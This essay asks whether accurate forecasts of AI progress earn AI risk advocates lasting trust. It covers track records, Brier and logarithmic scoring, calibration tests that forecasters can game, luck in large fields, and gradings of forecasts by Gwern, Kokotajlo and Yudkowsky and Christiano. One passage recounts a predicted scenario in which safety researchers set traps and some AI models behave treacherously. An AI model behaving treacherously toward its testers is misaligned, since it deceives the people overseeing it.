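# Whether accurate AI forecasts earn lasting trust for people who warn about AI risk

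## The claim that good forecasts earn trust for later

AI risk advocates are people and groups who argue in public that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction, and that governments or companies need to act before it does. Like any warning of an unprecedented harm, theirs cannot be checked against the event, because the event has not happened. If humans did go extinct, nobody would be left to acknowledge that the warning was right. Most listeners also cannot settle the technical arguments themselves, so they judge the speaker on other grounds.

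Listeners might ask whether someone warning about AI risk has been right before. Some advocates publish dated forecasts of AI progress that anyone can check within a few years, partly in the hope that accurate forecasts will make people believe them later, when belief would matter most. The hope is reasonable, and at least one former sceptic reports that something like this happened to him. But it depends on several claims about forecasters and audiences, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

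### Who the advocates are and what they expect

In 2025 Garrison Lovely, a journalist on assignment for MIT Technology Review, interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, his post about the interviews in the newsletter Obsolete, describes a small but influential circle of researchers and policy experts, many of whom would not call themselves "doomers". The circle includes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now writes forecasts full time. They commonly expect the danger to follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of people's intellectual work, though definitions vary. They argue that without more regulation, companies could build AGI and then fail to control it.

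Their estimates of how likely this is vary widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the AI company Anthropic on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris sees perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI stops people from living normally, whether because they are dead or because of side effects such as a major war. The blogger wennerberg (2026) quotes both figures in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* and doubts that many people outside the advocates' own community take such claims seriously. At a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, wennerberg's question about these activists drew a laugh from the audience. This was a single audience that had come to hear a critic of the industry, but its reaction gives an idea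 of how much trust the activists start with.

The forecasts that can be checked are mostly about how fast AI improves, a less dramatic subject. Much of that improvement depends on scaling, which means making AI models better by using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A few years ago, scaling mainly meant pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts pretraining as one of four drivers of progress. The others are reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task; test-time compute, which lets a model work for longer before it answers; and agent scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and carries out long tasks. In March 2025, Todd argued that all four would keep working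 through 2028. They were all still working in October 2026, and AI had improved faster over the previous 18 months than most forecasters, including Todd, had expected.

People who expect scaling to continue can predict what AI models will do by a given date, and readers can check those predictions when the date comes. But no one can use the same scaling curves to predict whether the resulting systems will turn against people.

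### Why a listener might reasonably care about a record

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers how a novice can choose between two supposed experts who contradict each other on a subject where the novice has no opinions worth relying on. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third-party appraisals of the experts (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

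The first four sources of evidence give a novice little help in deciding whom to trust on AI risk. The arguments depend on technical premises that each side disputes. Hinton and Bengio have the highest honours in their field, but many of their colleagues disagree with them. Each side can also point to the other's interests. Marx has described apocalypse scenarios as a science-fiction story that hypes AI companies' products, while David Sacks, who dismissed the advocates' case when he was a White House official, came to government from venture capital. Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence in any case.

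Goldman argues that a novice who cannot judge experts' answers today may still be able to judge their old ones, because laypeople can sometimes check a statement later that they could not check when it was made. For example, in 2000 only someone with the right training could do better than guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will know. If a person's predictions of this kind repeatedly come true, laypeople can infer that the person has some special knowledge or method, even if they have no idea what it is. Luck is a poor explanation when each question had a great many possible answers.

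An AI catastrophe would also become obvious to everyone eventually, but too late for the knowledge to be useful. The advocate therefore needs other claims that are hard to judge now, easy to judge soon, and related closely enough to the danger that getting them right gives people some reason to trust the warning. Forecasts of AI capabilities are the natural candidates.

### Forecasts, warnings and credibility

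A testable forecast has a date and a criterion by which others can later judge whether it came true. "By the end of 2027 an AI system will pass this examination" is one, if someone has specified the examination. A warning is a statement that harm may come unless someone acts, and it need not contain a testable forecast. IAI's *The philosophy of warnings* collects examples from philosophers, including Walter Benjamin's call to pull the brake on the train of progress. Benjamin gave no date, and it is hard to imagine what would have proved him wrong.

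A warning predicts harm unless people act, so if they act and the harm doesn't happen, it is hard to tell whether the warning worked or was mistaken. A warner also wants more from the audience than a forecaster does. In *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) study warnings of war as attempts to persuade, and look for greater attention, changed attitudes and preventive action among foreign policy-makers. A minister could fully accept a warning without taking preventive action.

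Credibility is how much more an audience believes a claim because of who makes it. Suppose a reader thinks a claim about AI catastrophe has a 2% chance of being true. An unsigned essay arguing for the claim would raise that to 3%, while the same essay signed by a forecaster the reader trusts would raise it to 8%. The forecaster's credibility with this reader on this claim is the difference, five percentage points. It might be zero with another reader or on another claim.

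Trust in a person and belief in their message can therefore change separately. Someone may come to fear AI after seeing what it can do, without thinking about any advocate. Someone may also come to trust the advocates more while still doubting their predictions, as the former sceptic mentioned above did. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote an article for Vox worrying that effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing good as efficiently as possible, was letting speculation about AI distract it from the world's poor. Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, he calls that judgement plainly wrong and says he trusts the people who predicted transformative AI "much, much more". Yet when one of them predicts economic growth of 30% a year, he is still extremely sceptical, though in 2015 he would have dismissed the prediction outright. A decade of being right thus earned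 this community a serious hearing from him, which is valuable, but not his agreement. Matthews is also a favourable case for the claim, because he had known these people for years and now works for a foundation that funds AI safety research.

Vindication is an outcome that an audience takes as showing that an earlier forecaster or warner was right. This definition deliberately depends on what the audience thinks, because people can feel vindicated by luck and skilled forecasters can go unrecognised. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of AI progress written before ChatGPT existed, has had about as clear a vindication as any document in the field. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through it with Kokotajlo and found it "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo conceded in the same conversation that the essay's predicted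 flood of AI propaganda had mostly not happened and that its passages on chip factories were too vague to grade properly, but these admissions did little to change the verdict.

### The argument in five premises

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano openly discussed building up credit in advance during a long debate about how abruptly AI would transform the world. Yudkowsky is among the earliest and most pessimistic AI risk advocates, and Christiano is an alignment researcher who expected a more gradual transformation. Christiano wanted the two of them to bet on near-term questions. Yudkowsky answered that no bet was necessary, because Christiano could start building a reputation immediately by saying what he thought was "bold and predictable" about the next five years. Yudkowsky offered two people as models. Demis Hassabis had foreseen that deep learning would work and would master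 Go, and Dario Amodei had foreseen what simply making language models larger would achieve. Christiano was unconvinced, writing that his own predictions all felt boring to him and that most real disagreements were modest.

Yudkowsky was talking about reputation among people who already followed AI closely and kept score. The wider hope extends the same reasoning to voters, journalists and ministers. Scott Alexander applied it to a general readership in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which presents Kokotajlo's later and far more alarming scenario by first telling readers how well the 2021 essay had held up. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

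1. A public record of forecasts can show skill.
2. Audiences notice such a record and reward it with trust.
3. Misses and early warnings cost less trust than hits earn.
4. Credit for forecasting what AI will be able to do carries over to claims about how dangerous it will be.
5. The credit lasts until the advocate needs it.

If all five are true, an advocate who forecasts AI progress well now can expect more people to believe a later warning. Each can be true to a degree, so a weakness in one would reduce this benefit before removing it entirely. Forecasts may also be worth publishing for reasons that don't depend on trust. Kokotajlo values detailed scenarios because writing one exposes gaps in the writer's thinking and gives people who disagree something specific to dispute.

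If premise 1 is false, some of the many people who make bold guesses about AI are right only by chance, and an audience that trusts them as a result is making a mistake. Advocates might still benefit from that mistake, but listeners would have no good reason to trust them, and the next person to make a lucky guess could be someone arguing that AI is harmless.

The worry behind premise 2 is that people can also be unaware of an excellent record. Goldman grants that novices only occasionally know experts' track records; a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. If the public is in the same position, forecasting earns trust only among the few who check forecasters' records, and an advocate who wants to reach anyone else would do better to work on the arguments or recruit respected allies.

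Premise 3 is about whether a forecaster's whole record gains more trust than it loses. If a forecaster is right a fraction *p* of the time, gains an amount of trust *g* from each hit and loses *c* from each miss, the record builds trust overall only when *p* × *g* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*. Someone who is right 70% of the time therefore gains trust overall only if a miss loses less than about 2.3 times what a hit gains. Early warnings make the balance worse, because a warning that came too soon looks the same as a wrong one until the harm arrives. Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, fears that loud claims about today's systems will lead people to ignore warnings when true AGI arrives, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. If premise 3 fails, forecasting in public is worse than saying nothing, whereas the failure of any other premise would mostly waste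 the advocate's effort.

At first sight, premise 4 seems to me the weakest of the five, because the forecasts and the warning are about different things. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) offers general support for it, arguing half in jest that people who saw through one hard question early may be worth following on others. Goldman's method is narrower. It uses a record within a domain to establish expertise in that domain, and what AI can do and whether it will escape control are not obviously in the same one. Christiano thought that his view of AGI drew on the same beliefs as his near-term forecasts, so the forecasts were a fair test of it. If the forecasts are not a fair test, success at them earns a forecaster respect as an analyst of the AI industry but gives their opinion on extinction no more weight than before.

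Some audiences already count it against warnings about AI risk when forecasts of fast progress seem to fail. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, Sacks declared that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", and his White House colleague Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI effectively disproved. According to Obsolete, Russell replied that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". His reasoning is fair, and Todd's scoring of the following year suggests that the two officials also spoke too soon about the pace of progress. But if advocates say that slow progress would not count against the warning, it is harder for them to argue that fast progress counts in its favour.

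Matthews took eleven years to come round, so trust can arrive late. It could also fade in the years between a good forecast and the decision it was meant to influence. If it fades quickly, an advocate should forecast shortly before the crucial moment, which is hard to do when people disagree about when that moment will come. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who is unsure of a speaker's motives and can learn about them only from what the speaker does. Consistently accurate information makes the speaker credible, and the speaker can then benefit from exploiting that reputation. A listener who understands this has reason to be most careful when a long-reliable source asks for something large, such as a halt to a trillion-dollar industry. An advocate's record may therefore have less influence than the advocate expected, even if trust has not faded.

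## When a correct forecast is evidence of skill

A public record of forecasts can show skill, as premise 1 requires. Scoring the probabilities themselves and comparing them with what other people were saying at the time is a better test of skill than counting how often someone was right. By a simple count, a person who forecasts only near-certainties will almost always be right, while someone who gives a 30% chance to an event that everyone else thinks impossible will usually look wrong, even if 30% is correct.

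### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a stated probability after the event. The most widely used is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecasts and what happened:

B = (1/N) × Σ (q − x)²

N is the number of forecasts, q is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Low scores are good. A forecast of 90% costs 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% costs 0.25 either way. The logarithmic score looks only at the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

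L = (1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the best possible score is zero. A 90% forecast scores −0.11 if it comes true and −2.30 if it fails. A forecaster who gave 0% to something that then happened scores minus infinity, which later correct forecasts cannot offset.

The logarithmic and Brier scores sometimes rank forecasters differently. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, imagines a football match that Brazil wins against Ghana. One forecaster had given 50% to a Brazil win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and another had given 55%, 45% and 0%. The second gets the better logarithmic score, having given the win a higher probability. The first gets the better Brier score, because the second had put all the remaining probability on a draw. This kind of difference doesn't arise with yes-or-no questions.

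Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 90% and 0.30 for claiming certainty. But this holds only if the reward is proportional to the score. In a winner-takes-all contest, players who are behind near the end do better to state certainties they don't believe and hope for luck. MacKay, who was leading a World Cup forecasting tournament in 2010, had the opposite incentive and switched to cautious probabilities to protect the lead. Public reputation is probably closer to a winner-takes-all contest than to a Brier score, so forecasters may be tempted to exaggerate.

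A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is only part of being good at forecasting. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) shows this with a simple case in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, and another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, where lower is better. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration score, which measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, and a refinement score, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among events given the same probability. The second forecaster's 0.25 comes entirely from refinement, because they can't tell which days will be wet.

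A forecaster can also sort events perfectly but give them the wrong probabilities, for example by saying 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one. That fault is easier to correct. Foster and Hart prove that replacing each forecast with how often the event has happened after that same forecast so far removes, in the long run, all the error due to poor calibration. A listener could do the same with an alarmist, reading "certain" as "40%", provided that the alarmist is more alarmed before things that happen than before things that don't.

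Pundits' forecasts often need a large correction. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote figures from the psychologist Philip Tetlock on ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave 65% to rosy scenarios that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak scenarios that happened 12% of the time. A listener who knows nothing else about an AI risk advocate or an AI enthusiast might reasonably start from numbers like these.

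### How far one outcome should move a listener

Scores summarise a long record, but a listener can judge a single forecast by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the outcome was on one view than on another. Suppose an informed view of AI gives an event a 40% chance and the common view gives it 10%. If the event happens, the ratio is 40 to 10, or 4 to 1 in favour of the informed view. If it doesn't, the ratio is 60 to 90, or 2 to 3, which counts mildly against the informed view.

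The listener multiplies their earlier odds by the ratio. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 9 that the informed view was the better one (a 10% chance) moves to 4 to 9 after a hit, or about 31%. After a miss they move to 2 to 27, or about 7%. The hit moves them further because the event was not likely even under the informed view, so a miss is no great surprise. The logarithm of the ratio is also the difference between the two views' logarithmic scores on that question.

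The 2016 American election is a real example. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) lists four published estimates of Hillary Clinton's chances on the morning of the vote: 72% from FiveThirtyEight, 91% from The New York Times, 98% from The Huffington Post and 99% from the Princeton Election Consortium. All four favoured Clinton, so all four were wrong if forecasts are scored only as right or wrong. But FiveThirtyEight gave a Clinton loss a 28% chance and Princeton gave it only 1%, a ratio of 28 to 1 in FiveThirtyEight's favour. If Clinton had won, the ratio would have favoured Princeton by less than 1.4 to 1.

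If two people with different views thought an outcome equally likely, that outcome is not evidence for one view over the other. If most real disagreements about AI's near future are small, as Christiano thought, forecasts can do little to settle them.

### Hits that share a cause

When forecasts are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so three hits at 4 to 1 make 64 to 1. Misses also count, and an informed forecaster should have many of them. If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 40% chance, the common view gives each 10%, and the forecaster is right about the chances, there will be about four hits and six misses. The combined ratio is then 4⁴ × (2/3)⁶, or roughly 22 to 1 in the forecaster's favour, although a newspaper could truthfully report that the forecaster was wrong more often than right. If the common view is right, there will be about one hit and nine misses, and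 the ratio will be about 10 to 1 against the forecaster.

Forecasts are independent here if, on either view, learning how one turned out would not change the probability of the next. Forecasts of AI progress often fail this condition. For example, three forecasts about an examination, a programming test and a company's revenue might all come true if scaling keeps working and all fail otherwise. Suppose the probability that scaling keeps working is 40% on the informed view and 10% on the common view. The first correct forecast favours the informed view by 4 to 1, as before. But it also shows that scaling has kept working, which makes the other two events certain on both views. They therefore add no evidence, and the three correct forecasts together favour the informed view by only 4 to 1, instead of the 64 to 1 they would give if they were independent.

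Real forecasts are rarely so closely linked. Still, if the two views disagree only about the shared cause, no number of correct forecasts can raise the ratio above 4 to 1. An advocate with thirty correct forecasts that all follow from "the curves will continue" has shown good judgement about one important question. That is some evidence of skill, since many people got the question wrong, but much less than thirty separate successes would be.

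Forecasters can deliberately exploit questions whose answers share a cause. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster in 2023 who must answer many questions about American politics in 2025 and thinks the presidential election is a coin toss. By picking a winner and basing every other answer on that guess, the forecaster gets an even chance of an excellent score and is much more likely to rank first than a rival who answers honestly. A shared cause can ruin a record just as quickly. After the 2016 election, Sam Wang, co-founder of the Princeton Election Consortium, blamed state polls for being off in a way not seen in earlier presidential elections.

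A forecaster's record is more informative when it includes forecasts that don't depend only on whether scaling continues, such as which technique will drive progress, which companies will lead, or how governments and the public will react. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay contained some of these forecasts, for example in its passage on AI propaganda.

### The winner of a large field

Even when questions are independent, it takes many of them to separate skill from luck. MacKay compares a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with one who is always 10 percentage points off, on events that are coin tosses. The worse forecaster has about a 16% chance of getting the better score over 100 questions, and about a 2% chance over 400. For two forecasters who typically differ by 10 points, MacKay suggests that a gap of 0.02 in their average Brier scores over 100 questions is good evidence of a real difference.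 In 2010, MacKay won by 0.002 over 64 matches, against a runner-up who had copied bookmakers' odds.

Those figures are for two people, and the danger of mistaking luck for skill is greater when an audience picks out the best of a crowd afterwards. If 1,000 people each make five independent bold guesses, each with a one-in-four chance of success, about one person should get all five right by luck, and readers will share that person's old posts.

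Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a forecasting tournament with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors were spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner most often ranked around 100th in underlying accuracy, and the very best contestants never won. The best contestants all gave nearly the same answers and so got nearly the same score. The mediocre contestants' scores varied more, and there were so many of these contestants that a few got lucky and beat the best. For example, if every event were a coin toss, a perfect forecaster would score exactly 25 in total, where the score is the sum of squared errors and lower is better. A forecaster who said 40% or 60% at random would score 26 on average but would have about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster.

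The result depends on the assumptions. When Aldous made every contestant less accurate, so that even the best were 15 points off, accuracy did improve the chance of winning, though less than one might guess. The simulation also treats contestants' errors as independent, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to err in the same direction. Aldous also cites evidence that skill persists. In the tournaments Tetlock helped to run, the top performers, known as superforecasters, stayed accurate on hundreds of questions over two further years. The evidence of their skill was their performance after they were selected. By the same reasoning, the forecasts that an AI risk advocate publishes after becoming famous for a good one are better evidence of skill than the famous forecast itself.

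### Bold calls and poor judgement

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme outcome can be evidence of poor forecasting ability. According to NYU Stern's summary, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the available information seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a hint predict them often and therefore get more of them right.

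People who judge forecasters only by whether they predicted an extreme event can favor the less accurate ones. Suppose inflation differs from its usual level by a random amount, and every forecaster sees a signal equal to that amount plus random noise. Both the amount and the noise follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. The best forecast is half the signal, because on average half of what the signal shows is noise, and its average squared error is 0.5. A forecaster who takes the signal at face value has an average squared error of 1. But if inflation rises 3 units above its usual level, the face-value forecaster has about a 69% chance of having predicted a rise of at least 2.5, compared with about 2% for the more accurate forecaster.

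Denrell and Fang found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in The Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters. Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts (six) had the worst record overall, with an average error of 41.5% against 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted a rise in inflation after visiting a Californian maker of $250 jeans that could not keep up with demand. Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

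Whether this carries over to AI is uncertain. A trader's review on the website Daily Speculations objects that the survey data run only from mid-2002 to mid-2005. A more relevant concern is that inflation in a stable economy tends to return to its usual level, so people who extrapolate tend to be wrong, while AI capabilities have kept climbing. If the consensus is too low year after year, as Todd found it had recently been for AI progress, a bold forecaster can be more accurate in ordinary years as well as dramatic ones.

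Likelihood ratios work well for this problem as long as the listener counts the misses. Suppose someone keeps giving 90% to dramatic events that the common view puts at 10%. Each hit multiplies the likelihood ratio in their favor by 9, and each miss divides it by 9, so one hit in four forecasts leaves the ratio at 1 to 81. Listeners who remember only the hit will put the ratio at 9 to 1.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

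Checking the calibration of a whole record would catch most people who overreact, but not a forecaster who knows about the check and sets out to pass it. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can choose probabilities, partly at random, so that the forecasts become calibrated in the long run whatever happens. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof and reports that journals had repeatedly rejected the earlier paper because the result "cannot be true".

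The proof treats forecasting as a game. Each day a rainmaker chooses the weather and a forecaster announces a chance of rain, rounded to the nearest 10%. Both may choose at random, and the rainmaker wants the forecaster to end up badly calibrated. Suppose at first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's method, and so can work out the true chance of rain each day and round it. On days with a forecast of 70%, the true chance is between 65% and 75%, so over enough of those days the frequency of rain will be between 60% and 80%. Whatever method the rainmaker uses, then, a forecaster who knows it can be calibrated to within 10 points.

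The surprising step uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. In a finite game where both players can randomise, if one player has a good enough reply to each of the opponent's methods, that player also has a single method that is good enough against all of them. The forecaster can use that method without knowing anything about the rainmaker or the weather. The forecaster must randomise, because a rainmaker who could predict the forecast could send rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and sunshine otherwise. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to bring the expected error down to 1/N, so about 1,000 daily forecasts are enough for an expected error of 10 percentage points.

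Probably no AI risk advocate is using this procedure, but anyone can easily do a cruder version by adding a hundred safe forecasts at 99% to their record and truthfully reporting excellent calibration.

Later researchers asked whether a better test was possible. In their 2011 survey, Foster and Vohra describe a discouraging result by Alvaro Sandroni. If a test ends after a fixed number of forecasts and reliably passes people who know the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can pass it too. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni, in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), conclude that a test that can be passed this way has "essentially no capacity to reject a strategic expert". Some other tests can fail every ignorant forecaster, but they may take extremely long to do so. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large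 numbers, which most computer scientists believe ordinary computers cannot do efficiently.

The most useful solution is to compare forecasters with each other. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, prove that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test based on the likelihood ratio between their forecasts can identify which one, in a fixed time and with any desired precision. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) explains that the only exception is when the uninformed expert's forecasts were close to the informed one's. The test may then fail to separate the two, but a listener loses little by trusting either. The guarantee does not hold if neither expert knows the true probabilities. Even so, an advocate who wants their record to count as evidence of skill should get a sceptic to answer the same questions on the same day, because a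 good score proves little without another forecaster's score to compare it with.

### Grading a story

All of these methods need a list of questions with probabilities attached. Some of the best-known AI forecasts are instead stories that follow one path, with no probabilities for the individual steps. If a story contains 20 independent claims that each had an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them do is about 1%. Grading the story as a whole would be unfair, so a grader has to split it into claims.

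A forecast's grade can depend on how the grader splits it into claims. Suppose a forecast says, "In 2026 a Chinese company releases a model that matches America's best, and Washington bans it from government computers." The model appears on time, but the ban doesn't happen. A grader who treats the sentence as one claim gives it 0 out of 1. One who separates the model from the ban gives it 1 out of 2, and one who also counts the company's nationality, the model's quality and the date separately gives it 4 out of 5.

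Splitting a story after the events makes this worse. Paleka and colleagues found this problem in collections of questions that researchers had written from old news reports to test language models. News reports mostly cover things that happened, so the questions lean towards events that occurred. Many were also absurdly specific, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. On one collection, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the answers right by using cues in the questions. Someone reading a 2021 essay in 2026 knows the news from the five years since and will notice the sentences that match it.

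Grading forecasts before all their deadlines have passed also biases the result. A claim that something will happen by 2030 can come true in 2026, but usually nobody can mark it false until 2030, so a tally of the claims already settled will contain too many hits. Counting only claims that could have been marked either true or false by the grading date avoids this bias.

A forecast's author knows best what a vague passage meant but has the most to gain from grading it generously. This is a weakness of reviews like the one Collier did with Kokotajlo. Critics, by contrast, have an incentive to grade harshly. It would be safer for someone with no stake to list the claims before the outcomes are known, for the author to confirm that the list is fair, and for two or more graders to work separately and publish their disagreements. The graders should also report how many passages were too vague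 to grade, because leaving those out raises the percentage marked correct.

The rule for giving a forecast partial credit needs to be written in advance, because if a predicted event happens a year late, one grader will call the forecast wrong and another will call it basically right. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that many experts in Tetlock's 20-year study treated their own wild misses as near misses. Reporting the size of the error, such as "fourteen months late" or "60% of the predicted spending", avoids some of the disagreement because readers can decide for themselves how much the error matters.

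Even a fair tally of 14 correct claims out of 20 is not yet evidence of skill, because well-informed people at the time might have expected 13 of them. To get a likelihood ratio, the grader needs to know what others would have said, which is hard to reconstruct years later. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. A grader who searches old articles for the common view of AI in 2021 may likewise find too many articles whose predictions came true. A better baseline is a set of probabilities or a rival story that someone who disagreed wrote down at the time, because the same graders can then apply the same rules to both forecasts.

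## Who has been right about AI progress

Few people who made famous forecasts about AI had an opponent who answered the same questions at the same time. Most of the record consists of essays that admirers, critics or the writers themselves graded later. It also includes one numerical disagreement between two advocates and some more recent surveys in which several groups answered identical questions. People who expected fast progress have generally been more accurate than people who didn't, but many of those who expected it were not AI risk advocates.

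### The early case for scaling

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model 117 times larger than GPT-2. Few researchers took much interest. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that they were missing the main result, which was that performance had kept improving with size, at about the rate OpenAI had predicted from smaller models, and showed no sign of levelling off. Gwern concluded that it would be "both possible and useful" to build models with trillions of parameters.

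This was right, and unpopular at the time. The forecast was loose, though, because Gwern made the outcome depend on how much companies invested and left open whether the 2020s would bring "sigmoid or singularity", meaning progress that flattens out or keeps accelerating. Gwern also admitted being surprised by GPT-3, having suspected that the curves had already started to bend, so much of the credit belongs to the OpenAI researchers who had published them. Gwern thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach, let alone start an "arms race", but several built their own versions of GPT-3 within two years.

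In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern (2022) made more specific predictions for the following two years and later annotated them. Gwern predicted that AI would learn to generate video next and music at some point after that, and that it might soon improve suddenly at mathematics. These predictions have held up well. But Gwern also expected the big technology companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. OpenAI released ChatGPT about six months later, and its rivals hurried to follow. Gwern now calls that prediction the most important wrong one of the set, and adds that nobody could have foreseen what happened.

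### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, describing 2022 as realistically as possible and then each later year in the same way, taking the previous years as given. Kokotajlo expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from the story, and challenged anyone who later criticized it for this to show an equally detailed story they had written in 2021.

Several passages now read like summaries of the news. In the 2023 section, the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue is "high enough to recoup training costs within a year or so". In 2024, China and the United States are in a "full-on chip battle" with export controls, which actually began in 2022. In 2025, making models bigger is "not what's cool anymore", and developers instead let models run for longer inside "bureaucracies", in which models write notes to themselves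 and pass work to one another. This fairly describes today's reasoning models and agents. In 2026, "the age of the AI assistant has finally dawned", but economic growth has not yet sped up.

Kokotajlo also predicted how people would react to evidence of danger. In the 2025 section, safety researchers set traps to see whether AI models will behave treacherously, and some do. Hardly anyone is shocked, because other researchers can set up tests that give the opposite result. Collier thought much of this had happened on schedule.

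The essay's wrong predictions are as specific as its correct ones. It predicted that the chip shortage would ease in 2024, that excitement about chatbots would fade, and that by 2026 the internet would have split into four territories with separate censorship and propaganda. It also predicted that AI agents would come from training language models on games, beginning with the negotiation game Diplomacy, but companies trained them on mathematics, programming and web research. The essay also mentions "Harris' election" in 2024.

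The most systematic grading is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), which covers 35 claims about 2022 to 2024. The grader marked 19 of them completely right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. Accuracy fell each year, from 7 of 9 claims completely right for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. Technical claims were generally more accurate than claims about society. The grader spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on the later scenario AI 2027.

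Graders can disagree about even a short sentence. Kokotajlo wrote of 2024, "We don't see anything substantially bigger." The 2025 grader listed this among the essay's most impressive predictions, but Collier listed it among the things that hadn't happened, because companies trained some bigger models in 2024.

Astral Codex Ten wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then immediately took this back and listed some errors. Nineteen out of 35 is well short of all, but very good for a story that had to include so many specific details. Kokotajlo told Collier that he got the model sizes by extending trends in work by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and the rest by asking what the obvious next step would be once a technology existed. He said that getting the exact years right was partly luck.

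### The Olympiad disagreement

During their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano found one question on which their probabilities differed. Yudkowsky gave a probability of "at least 16%", and Christiano 8%, that an AI built before the contest would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano said in advance how much each outcome of the bet should count. An AI winning gold was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, so it would double the odds in Yudkowsky's favour, which Christiano called "1 bit of epistemic credit". If no AI won gold, the odds would shift towards Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1. Christiano added that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so observers could reasonably shift their odds by less.

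In July 2025 systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and reached the gold standard. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard of prominent predictions, lists this as a hit for Yudkowsky. But Yudkowsky gave it a 16% chance, so he expected it not to happen. He was closer than Christiano, and a reader who had answered Christiano's post with 30% was closer than either. Another reader thought most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%. Christiano admitted this made him uneasy, and said he would have liked Yudkowsky's position to be the more unusual one.

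The result was also close. The systems solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, wrote in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and that the sixth was far beyond anything AI had solved. If one more problem had been that hard, Christiano might have won the point even though AI was just as capable. A year later, several systems got full marks.

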